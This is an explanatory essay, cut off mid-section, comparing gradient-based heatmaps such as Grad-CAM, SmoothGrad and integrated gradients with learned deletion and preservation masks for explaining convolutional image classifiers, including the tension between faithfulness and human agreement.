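# Learned masks and gradient heatmaps as explanations of convolutional image classifiers

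## What an explanation of an image classifier claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "ladybug" or "glioma". Convolutional neural networks have done much of this work since about 2012. Their behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by a training procedure rather than written by a person, and they give no reason for the labels they return. A visual explanation is a map over the picture that gives part of the reason by marking the regions that led to the label.

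Researchers make such maps in two main ways. A gradient-based heatmap is computed from the network's derivatives and internal activations. A learned mask is found by searching for either the smallest region that sharply lowers the class score when hidden, or the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is hidden. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has no consensus on what these maps are for. Heatmaps and masks disagree partly for this reason, since they are often answers to different questions.

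### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. A filter slides across the image, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. The results from one filter, usually after a step called ReLU sets negative values to zero, form a grid called a feature map. The next layer's filters slide over the feature maps of the layer before, and pooling steps in between shrink the grids. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) gives edges as typical of what early layers extract and car headlights as typical of later ones. Later feature maps hold richer content but at lower resolution. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, an image of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as feature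 maps of 7 by 7 cells.

The last layer turns all this into one number per class, the class score before softmax, or logit. Softmax then converts the logits S into probabilities that sum to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Papers use "class score" for either the logit or the probability. A probability can rise because the logits of other classes fall, with no new evidence for the class itself. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images typical of a class. The probability also flattens out near 1, because its derivative with respect to its own logit is P_c(1 − P_c), which is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99.

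The gradient of the score is the list of its derivatives with respect to every pixel. Backpropagation, also used to train the network, computes them all in one backward pass. If the pass stops early, at a convolutional layer, it gives the derivatives with respect to that layer's activations. Grad-CAM, the best-known heatmap, starts from these derivatives.

Convolutional classifiers are still in ordinary use alongside vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, name clinical triage and autonomous navigation among the areas where deep convolutional networks support decisions. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) compares several convolutional networks with transformers, including one designed for devices with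 little computing power.

### Sensitive, necessary, sufficient

The gradient measures sensitivity, or how fast the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues took a large derivative to mean that the pixel needs to change least to move the score most. They added that one could expect such pixels to lie on the object, but this is a guess about the classifier and does not follow from the mathematics.

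Sensitivity is an odd measure of importance because it may not depend on the image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that the gradient of a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, is w for every image. The map would be identical for a cat and an empty street, so it would explain neither. The problem is smaller for deep networks because they are not linear, but Fong and Vedaldi think it remains.

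Masks involve large changes to the image. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two regions. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part of the image whose removal prevents a confident classification, and a deletion mask is an attempt to find it. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part that allows a confident classification on its own, and a preservation mask is an attempt to find that. The two regions can differ greatly. In their photograph of several seals, a scrap of one seal's face, with whiskers, was enough for the classifier to give "seal" a probability above 90%, though a person would struggle to recognise it. To destroy the classification, the search had to remove a much larger region that included the evidence of all the seals.

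The notions differ because information in an image can be redundant. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that a pixel can have a strong local effect on the output even when the same information appears elsewhere in the image, and that a pixel with a small gradient may still be necessary for the prediction.

### Two patches

As a toy example, suppose a classifier depends on only two patches of an image, say the faces of two seals, with strengths a and b between 0 and 1. The class score is min(1, a + b), so evidence adds up until the score reaches 1. In this image both faces are fully visible, so a = b = 1.

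| Question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which patch is the score sensitive to? | The sum is 2, so a tiny change in a or b leaves the score at 1 and both derivatives are 0 | Neither |
| Which patch matters if it alone goes? | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 | Neither |
| What must go for the score to collapse? | min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 | Both |
| What is enough to keep the score? | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 | Either one |

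All four answers are correct. A better algorithm would not make them agree, because each describes a different experiment on the same function. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach the same view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction's credit among its inputs. They conclude that when two such methods differ, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because each rests on its own assumptions about what importance means.

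The table also shows how easily a reader can infer too much from a mask. Either face is enough for the classifier, so a deletion mask has to cover both even though the classifier doesn't need both. A preservation mask that shows only face a does not mean that b is irrelevant, because b would preserve the score equally well and the search happened to settle on a. If the mask can take values between 0 and 1, keeping half of each face also preserves the score, with the same total penalty as keeping one face whole.

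The example comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), who used a small network of this kind in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal can both miss inputs that matter. The cause is called saturation. If the image is dimmer, with a = b = 0.3, the sum is 0.6 and each derivative jumps from 0 to 1, though the classifier is the same. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports this dimming experiment on a real network, Inception, using thirty random photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images. As the pixel values were scaled up from zero, the top class's softmax output flattened before the image reached full brightness. Softmax would produce some flattening by itself, but the activations of intermediate layers levelled off as well.

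*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured how often real photographs contain several sufficient regions. It divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original probability in VGG, an older convolutional network. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, roughly a fifth of the area. The widest search found only one such region in 79% of images and two that shared no patch in 15%; few images had more. (The paper also gives an average of 1.87 separate regions per image, which does not fit those percentages.) When regions could overlap by one patch, 59% of images had only one. The search did not try every combination, so it could have missed regions. These results suggest that a sizeable minority of images have completely separate sufficient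 regions, and that partial redundancy is common.

The toy example leaves out two complications. The first is the fill, the content that replaces hidden pixels. The example removed a patch by setting it to 0, but no pixel value in a photograph reliably means "nothing here". Suppose the fill is a blur that leaves half of each patch's signal. With both faces blurred, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the score does not change, so a search for a deletion mask finds nothing, even though the classifier depends only on the faces. A fill can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch that the classifier treats as grass, which raises the score of animals that often appear on grass. Fong and Vedaldi accordingly hold that an explanation's meaning depends largely on what it means to vary the input.

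The other complication is that revealing more of an image can change its label. The toy score is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the image never lowers it. For monotonic classifiers, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves that every sufficient region overlaps every region whose removal changes the label. If a sufficient region did not overlap a region of the second kind, removing the second region would leave the sufficient one fully visible, and the label would not change. But image classifiers are not monotonic. In one photograph that ResNet-50 labels "ladybug" when the whole image is visible, Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for that label. When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both ten and twenty), the label changed to "eft", a young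 newt.

Kelly and Chockler's sufficient regions cover about 4% of the image on average across three networks, while Shitole and colleagues often needed a fifth of the image. Much of the gap probably comes from how Kelly and Chockler define sufficiency, which in its basic form requires only that the label remain the most probable one, however low its probability falls. In one example, a handful of pixels kept the label "washbasin" with a probability of 0.04, down from 0.6 for the full image. Masks from two papers therefore can't be compared without a stated threshold for "sufficient".

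### Faithfulness and human agreement

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier actually uses. Similar-sounding definitions of it can differ when applied to the two patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, requires a map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Removing face a alone does not affect the output, but removing it together with b does. If the second result counts as influence, a mask that shows only face a fails this definition because it omits b, even though it correctly shows a sufficient region.

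Fong and Vedaldi offer a solution by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to some set of changes. The explanation is faithful to the extent that its predictions are accurate. By this definition, each row of the table is faithful for its own kind of change, and the zeros in the top row are not a prediction about deleting both faces.

Human agreement, a separate property, is how well a map matches the regions that people annotate, look at or choose. A common measure is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's highest point falls on the annotated object. Such measures don't use the classifier's response to any input, so they don't test faithfulness. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which introduces a small convolutional network for crop diseases, notes that a plausible-looking map is not in itself evidence of faithfulness.

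The two properties conflict when the classifier relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label names. Dabkowski and Gal imagine a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed with snow. A network could label every bear correctly by detecting snow. Let a now be the strength of the bear and b that of the snow, and let the score be simply b. The disagreements in the table then disappear, because the gradient is 0 for the bear and 1 for the snow, removing the snow destroys the score, and the snow alone is enough to produce it. A map would have to misrepresent this classifier to win the pointing game, since every faithful map misses the bear.

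In the mixed case, a preservation mask can be correct but incomplete. If the score is min(1, a + b), where a is the evidence from the bear and b the evidence from the snow, and both are in view, the mask may show only the bear. People would agree with that explanation, but the same classifier would give an empty snowfield the full score for "polar bear".

The distinction between human agreement and faithfulness matters in practice for medical images. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to distinguish three brain tumours, with and without an extra objective that encourages consistent heatmaps when the image is flipped or cropped. The extra objective raised the pointing-game hit rate, a measure of human agreement, from 27% to 36%. They also ran three tests of faithfulness,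 which hide or restore pixels in the order of the heatmap and record the classifier's response. One result improved, one worsened and one did not change. The experiment therefore shows a clear gain in human agreement with no matching gain in faithfulness. It does not establish that faithfulness stayed the same, because neither change exceeded the spread between data splits and the experiment used a single random seed.

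For pituitary tumours, the same networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the heatmap's highest point fell on the tumour in 7% of images without the extra objective and 13% with it. The heatmaps may be poor, or the networks may be relying on something other than the tumour; earlier work had shown that non-tumour cues predict the tumour type in this dataset. The pointing game cannot distinguish these possibilities. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps in mammography, includes a more direct check that needs no heatmap. The audit fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, measures the drop in the classifier's score, and subtracts the average drop from filling in same-shaped regions elsewhere in the breast. A result above zero means that the classifier relies on the lesion more than on random tissue.

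## The case for gradient-based heatmaps

Software that trains a neural network already computes gradients, so a gradient-based heatmap takes only a few more lines of code. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass for the class scores and one backward pass that stops at a late layer. It involves no search, and the same network and image give the same map every time. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM took about 0.03 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while Score-CAM, which masks the image with each feature map in turn and reruns the network each time, took about 4 seconds.

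Grad-CAM also does not alter the photograph. When a mask replaces part of the image, the class score may fall because the fill makes the picture look strange rather than because evidence is missing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raise this concern about any test that alters pixels, since the network may never have seen such images in training. A derivative taken at the original image avoids this problem, but it only describes how the score responds to small changes.

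A gradient-based heatmap can explain any class, not just the predicted one, because the backward pass can start from any logit. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a "tiger cat" map that covers only the cat and a "boxer" map that covers only the dog. The method also works for any other differentiable output, such as a word in a generated caption. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) adds that methods with access to the network's internals can help locate the layers or filters behind a mistaken association, which methods that only edit the input cannot do.

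Grad-CAM produces a coloured overlay that people can read without training, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the method in three steps. But how easy a heatmap is to read depends partly on display choices. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map may come out almost entirely black unless the software caps these values.

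### Maps with a value for every pixel

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose weights can be read directly as the importance of each pixel. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so Simonyan and colleagues approximated it near the given image I₀ with a linear formula:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The logit of class c, S_c, has three derivatives at each pixel, one per colour channel, and the map keeps the largest absolute value. To locate objects with these maps, a colour-segmentation step spread the brightest areas over whole objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, this method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on labels, since the winner had trained on object locations, though it is partly due to the segmentation. The maps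 themselves are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that look irrelevant.

Guided backpropagation gives a sharper picture. It grew out of the deconvnet, a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that runs a network's operations in reverse, from a chosen activation back to the pixels. The deconvnet relies on a record of where each max-pooling layer found its largest value. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without max-pooling, and for its higher layers the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure. Their remedy changes what happens at each ReLU. Let x be the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and g the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. The plain gradient passes g on where x is positive, the deconvnet passes it on where g is positive, and guided backpropagation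 requires both:

g′ = g · [x > 0] · [g > 0]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation blocks signals from neurons that would lower the activation under study. The maps are crisp, but as Springenberg and colleagues note, they are no longer true gradients. The method also loses much of its ability to produce a different map for each class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its cat and dog maps were nearly identical for the photograph of the two animals. It later failed tests that randomise the network's weights.

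SmoothGrad addresses the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that it came from derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances. They followed the derivatives for a single pixel while changing the image by an amount too small for a person to see. The derivatives swung widely, although the network labelled every image along the way correctly. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps M_c of n noisy copies of the image:

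M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M_c(x + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²)

About 50 noisy copies were enough, with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. This requires 50 backward passes instead of one and loses the advantage of using only the original photograph. After inspecting 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps more coherent than plain gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. But they accept that the scattered pixels may matter to the network, in which case smoothing hides relevant pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up maps of influential pixels in training images, still treats the question as open.

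Fong and Vedaldi object that the gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every image, and smoothing does not solve this problem. For example, the two-pixel classifier f = 3x₁ + x₂ has the gradient (3, 1) for every image. The usual reply is to multiply the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel. The image (1, 0) then gets the map (3, 0) and the image (0, 2) gets (0, 2), which are the amounts that the pixels add to the score. Fong and Vedaldi reach the same product by multiplying the image by a mask of ones and differentiating with respect to the mask. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting a pixel to zero, and they found the resulting maps much clearer than plain gradients.

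The reply settles the linear case, but setting a pixel to zero is a choice of fill, even if nobody edits the image. If zero stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. A sharp edge in the map may also just be an edge in the photograph. In a deep network, the product is still zero wherever the gradient is zero, so saturation remains a problem.

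Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the actual image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but along the path from 0 to 2 the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in f. For the two seal faces, with the score min(1, a + b), each face gets 0.5. The values always add up to F(x) − F(x′), where F is the class probability and x′ is the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral to within 5%.

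Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms because they could not find an experiment that separates a bad map from a badly behaved network. They prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a path, only integrated gradients, which uses a straight line, always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles. The axioms still leave open the choice of baseline, the input that the map compares the image with. Sarpong and Commey list a blurred image, the average of the data and a sample from the training set as other possible baselines. The choice of method also remains partly open. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while a rival method that averages over the orders in which inputs can be switched on gives each input half. They call a preference between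 the two somewhat subjective.

### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping gives up pixel detail and works on the grid of the last convolutional layer. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced it for networks with a particular ending: global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, followed by a single layer of weights. Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and w_k^c the weight that connects channel k to class c. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

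S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij ]

The second form only swaps the order of the sums. The bracketed term is what position (i, j) contributes to the logit, and the grid of these terms is the class activation map. For such a network, the map is an exact breakdown of the logit.

The drawback is that many networks end differently. VGG ends with several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, so researchers had to replace those layers and retrain the network. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, this raised VGG's classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

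Grad-CAM recovers the weights from the gradient instead. In a network with global average pooling, the derivative of S_c with respect to A^k_ij is w_k^c/Z at every position, so the gradient already contains the weight. Other networks have gradients too, even if they vary from one position to the next, and Grad-CAM takes their average:

1. Run the image through the network and pick the logit S_c of the class in question.
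2. Backpropagate from S_c to the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer.
3. Average the gradients of each channel to get its weight: α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

Step 4 applies a ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted those classes as well and located objects less accurately. The last convolutional layer is the usual choice because it has the richest features that still correspond to positions in the image. In VGG its grid is 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Enlarging the map by interpolation smooths the blocks but adds no detail. A Grad-CAM map can therefore show that the cat matters without showing that its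 stripes do. Selvaraju and colleagues restore some detail with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map.

Grad-CAM was tested at locating objects in ImageNet images by drawing a box around the largest region above 15% of the map's peak. With one guess, its localisation error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient and 57.2% for class activation mapping on the retrained network. With five guesses, class activation mapping was slightly better, at 45.1% against 46.4%. These figures measure agreement with boxes drawn by people. A comparison with occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records the drop in the score, tests faithfulness more directly. In the cat and dog photograph, the Grad-CAM maps looked very similar to the occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation. If the resemblance held generally, Grad-CAM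 could replace deletion experiments, but one photograph can't establish that.

### What averaging loses

Step 3 is harmless when all the gradients in a channel are equal. When they differ, the average can have the wrong sign for the position that matters. Suppose a channel's feature map is a 2 by 2 grid with a single active cell:

| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM (activation × average gradient) | Activation × own gradient |
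| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 4 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM marks the top left as evidence for the class. But if the four gradients are the weights of a final linear layer, the activation there lowers the logit by 4. The final ReLU does not remove this error, because the heatmap value there, +2, is positive.

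Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose to skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then sums over the channels:

H_c = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k

Here ⊙ means multiplication position by position, so this is gradient times input applied to feature maps instead of pixels. If the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the values of H_c add up to the logit, apart from a constant. HiResCAM is then guaranteed to show how much each position raised or lowered the logit. Draelos and Carin show why this could matter in medicine, using a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

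The criticism applies to fewer networks than the example might suggest. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end in global average pooling and one layer of weights, so class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at their last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare the methods. In VGG the maps can differ, but HiResCAM has no guarantee there either, because VGG has several fully connected layers. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to cells in the layer's grid, not to regions of the photograph. Each cell in a late layer responds to a large part of the image, but enlarging the map assumes that the cell responds mainly to the area directly beneath it.

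HiResCAM's maps also match objects less well than Grad-CAM's. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, Draelos and Carin measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover. The overlap was 31.8% with Grad-CAM and 29.1% with HiResCAM for the modified ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% for the DenseNet. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, who for most classes more often picked Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, workers chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

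Draelos and Carin reply that a map shouldn't be judged by its overlap with the object, because the network may not be using the object, as with the polar bears and the snow. But they also take HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that the networks partly rely on the background. That inference is weaker, because overlap is also low when a map marks only a small, informative part of the object, such as a dog's face.

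### Recent variants

Later work has mostly tried to make the maps cover more of what the network uses. XGrad-CAM still uses gradients, weighting each channel by the products of its activations and gradients. In tests by Dekdegue and colleagues, it was as fast as Grad-CAM and did somewhat better on average drop. Average drop is the percentage by which the class probability falls when the image is multiplied by the map, which darkens unmarked areas. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, it was 26.3% for Grad-CAM and 22.5% for XGrad-CAM.

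Fusion-CAM, the method that Dekdegue and colleagues propose, combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. It first sets the lowest 10% of Grad-CAM values to zero to remove background noise. It then multiplies the image by each of the two maps, measures how much higher the class probability is than for a black image, and uses the results as weights to add the maps together. Finally, it merges this sum with the Score-CAM map, after weighting each in the same way. If the two maps have values L₁ and L₂ at some pixel, their similarity there is S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|, and the fused value is

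S · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) · (L₁ + L₂)/2

Combining values of 0.9 and 0.8 gives about 0.90, which is close to the larger value. Combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.58, which is close to their average. A pixel therefore stays bright when its two values agree and dims when they disagree.

Fusion-CAM cut the average drop to 13.3%, the best result among the seven methods tested. Nearly two thirds of the improvement over Grad-CAM came from adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps, which brought the figure down to 18.0%. Fusion-CAM also has an advantage on this measure because it sets its weights by masking the image in the same way as the test does. Results were mixed when pixels were gradually revealed or removed in the order of the map. With revealing, the area under the probability curve rose from 61.2% for Grad-CAM to 67.1%, where higher is better. With removal, it rose from 18.2% to 19.3%, where lower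 is better. Fusion-CAM took 4.2 seconds per image, about 150 times as long as Grad-CAM, and it relies on edited images, so it loses two of the main advantages of gradient-based heatmaps.

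## The case for masks optimised for each image

A learned mask specifies an edit to an image, such as blurring one region, and comes with the class score of the edited image. Anyone who can run the network can repeat the edit and check the score. Fong and Vedaldi based their 2017 case for masks on this testability.

"Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation" treats explanations as rules that predict how a classifier responds. One rule for a robin detector is that it responds exactly when the image shows a robin. Another is that its answer stays the same when the image rotates by up to θ degrees. A rule can be accurate without being useful, since the rotation rule is trivially true at θ = 0. The most useful version has the largest θ for which the rule holds, because it implies the rule for every smaller θ. Similarly, hiding the whole image will nearly always destroy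 the score, so a deletion mask is most informative when it identifies the smallest region that does so.

A gradient also predicts how the classifier's output will change, but only for tiny changes to the image, and people may read a heatmap as a prediction about large ones. In Fong and Vedaldi's photograph of a truck, a heatmap method called contrastive excitation backpropagation highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box over the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered it sharply. Anyone who defends the heatmap by saying it was never meant to predict the effect of blurring would have to specify an edit whose effect it does predict.

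### The deletion and preservation objectives

Let x₀ be the image and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it with the fill, and values in between mix the two. Φ(x₀; m) is the edited image and f_c its class score, for which Fong and Vedaldi used the softmax probability. The two searches are:

Deletion: minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Preservation: minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

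The bars with subscript 1 stand for a sum of absolute values, so the first term measures how much of the image the mask removes (deletion) or keeps (preservation). The number λ weights this term. In the deletion search, removing one more pixel improves the objective only if it lowers the probability by more than λ.

Trying every mask is impossible, so the search uses gradient descent. With Fong and Vedaldi's usual settings, for the network GoogLeNet, it runs as follows:

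1. Start with a mask of 28 by 28 values that removes a disc in the centre of the image, the smallest disc that suppresses the score by 99%.
2. Enlarge the mask eightfold, to 224 by 224 pixels, and smooth it.
3. Shift the mask by a random 0 to 3 pixels and blur the image wherever the mask is low.
4. Run the network on the edited image and backpropagate to get the derivative of the objective with respect to each of the 784 mask values.
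5. Adjust the values with Adam, a standard optimiser, and return to step 2, for 300 steps in all.

Masks optimised for each image also rely on gradients. A plain gradient map uses one gradient, taken at the original image, whereas the mask search uses hundreds, each taken at a different edited version of it. This lets the search track how the score responds to large changes in the image. Fong and Vedaldi filled the masked regions with blur by default, but also tried a constant colour and random noise.

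### Why the plain objective finds artefacts

The deletion objective favours any small edit that lowers the score, and often a smaller edit than hiding the object will do this. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes that make the network give a wrong label. A mask whose value can be set separately at every pixel can produce such changes.

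In one of Fong and Vedaldi's two examples, a photograph of a cup, the search produced a mask with structured swirls along the rim, and the network no longer recognised the cup. In the other, a photograph of a pole against the sky, the search left the pole in place and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Dabkowski and Gal found a mask that barely changed a photograph of a tabby cat but stopped the network from recognising the cat. The predictions from these masks are true, since the score does fall, but they describe the network's behaviour on images that it would almost never be given in use.

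Blur helps, because a constant colour or noise can create sharp contrasts more easily. Fong and Vedaldi add three restrictions on the mask.

The first is a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. In a row of four pixels, the masks 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 remove the same amount, but the first mask has three jumps and the second has one. Fong and Vedaldi raise each difference to the third power, so one jump of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two steps of 0.5 add a total of 0.25. The penalty therefore favours connected regions with soft edges.

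The second restriction is low resolution. Each of the 784 values controls a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the mask cannot contain fine swirls. The third is the random shift, known as jitter. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the image will fail after a shift of a few pixels, and the search then has no reason to keep it. The full objective is

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[ f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); m)) ]

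where ∇m(u) is the change in the mask around pixel u, β = 3, and E_τ is the average over random shifts τ.

In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) tested their own mask method, I-GOS, without the total variation penalty, using a separate mask value for every pixel. To compute deletion and insertion scores, they removed or revealed pixels in the order given by the map, as in the Fusion-CAM tests, with blur as the fill. Without the penalty, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but the insertion score worsened from 0.52 to 0.37. Artefacts would be expected to produce this pattern, because an edit can disrupt the network's output without covering anything the network recognises, so a good deletion score is weak evidence by itself.

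The restrictions are assumptions about what an explanation looks like, so the method will do badly where a network relies on something thin or scattered. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks were poor for very small objects, and attributed this to the penalties on size and variation. Qi and colleagues sometimes needed the full 224 by 224 resolution to capture thin parts, but artefacts are easiest to produce at that resolution.

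### What the 2017 masks found

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their deletion masks were small. They thresholded each method's map at a series of values, drew the tightest box around what remained, blurred the image inside the box and measured the class probability. For each level of suppression, they recorded the smallest box that achieved it. The learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average at 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% suppression. This result supports the method, but the comparison favours it because the method had optimised its masks for the same kind of edit on the same network, and because a box suits a map with one compact region better than a map with a few stray bright pixels at the edges.

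A second test checked whether each mask works only because of its exact shape. Fong and Vedaldi blurred the masks further, turned them into black-and-white shapes at a range of thresholds, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images, filling the removed areas with blur, noise or a constant colour. With all three fills, the probability fell quickly as the threshold rose and the shapes removed more of the image. Some fall is inevitable when more of an image is removed, so the speed of the fall is the relevant result. If the masks' effect had been an artefact of fine detail or of one kind of fill, the probability would likely not have fallen so quickly in all three cases.

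Researchers can also use masks to test a hypothesis across many images. Fong and Vedaldi had noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more to the classifier than their feet. They took 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes in which people had marked the positions of eyes and feet, and averaged the mask over a 5 by 5 window around each point. In all 76 classes, the masks removed more at the eyes than at the feet. The average mask value, which is lower where more is removed, was 3.82 times as high at the feet as at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times as high for bison. Position may account for part of the gap, because the search starts from a disc in the centre and feet are often near the edge of a photograph.

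The masks also changed when the network's behaviour changed but the picture looked the same to a person. Fong and Vedaldi computed masks for photographs and for adversarial versions of them. A small network trained only on the masks could tell which kind of image a mask came from with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the mask to the adversarial image restored the network's original label in 41% of 5,000 cases. The mask's blur can remove faint noise anywhere in the image, so some of this recovery may have little to do with the mask's position.

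Fong and Vedaldi claim more than their experiment shows when they describe the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck as "minimally sufficient parts". They found these regions by deletion, which does not test whether the face alone would keep the score high. Their method did reveal, unexpectedly, that a classifier for chocolate sauce relied more on a spoon than on the jar, which people could then check by hand.

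### Extremal perturbations

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a review of methods for brain images, lists two weaknesses of optimised masks: the artefacts, and the settings that users must choose to balance the parts of the objective. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi had already addressed the second weakness in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). They object that the old objective adds a class score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Different values of λ₁ and λ₂ give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

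Their solution is to fix the area. An extremal perturbation is the mask with the largest effect on the score among all sufficiently smooth masks of a given area. For preservation, with S_c as the logit, a as the fraction of the image to keep and N as the number of pixels, the problem is:

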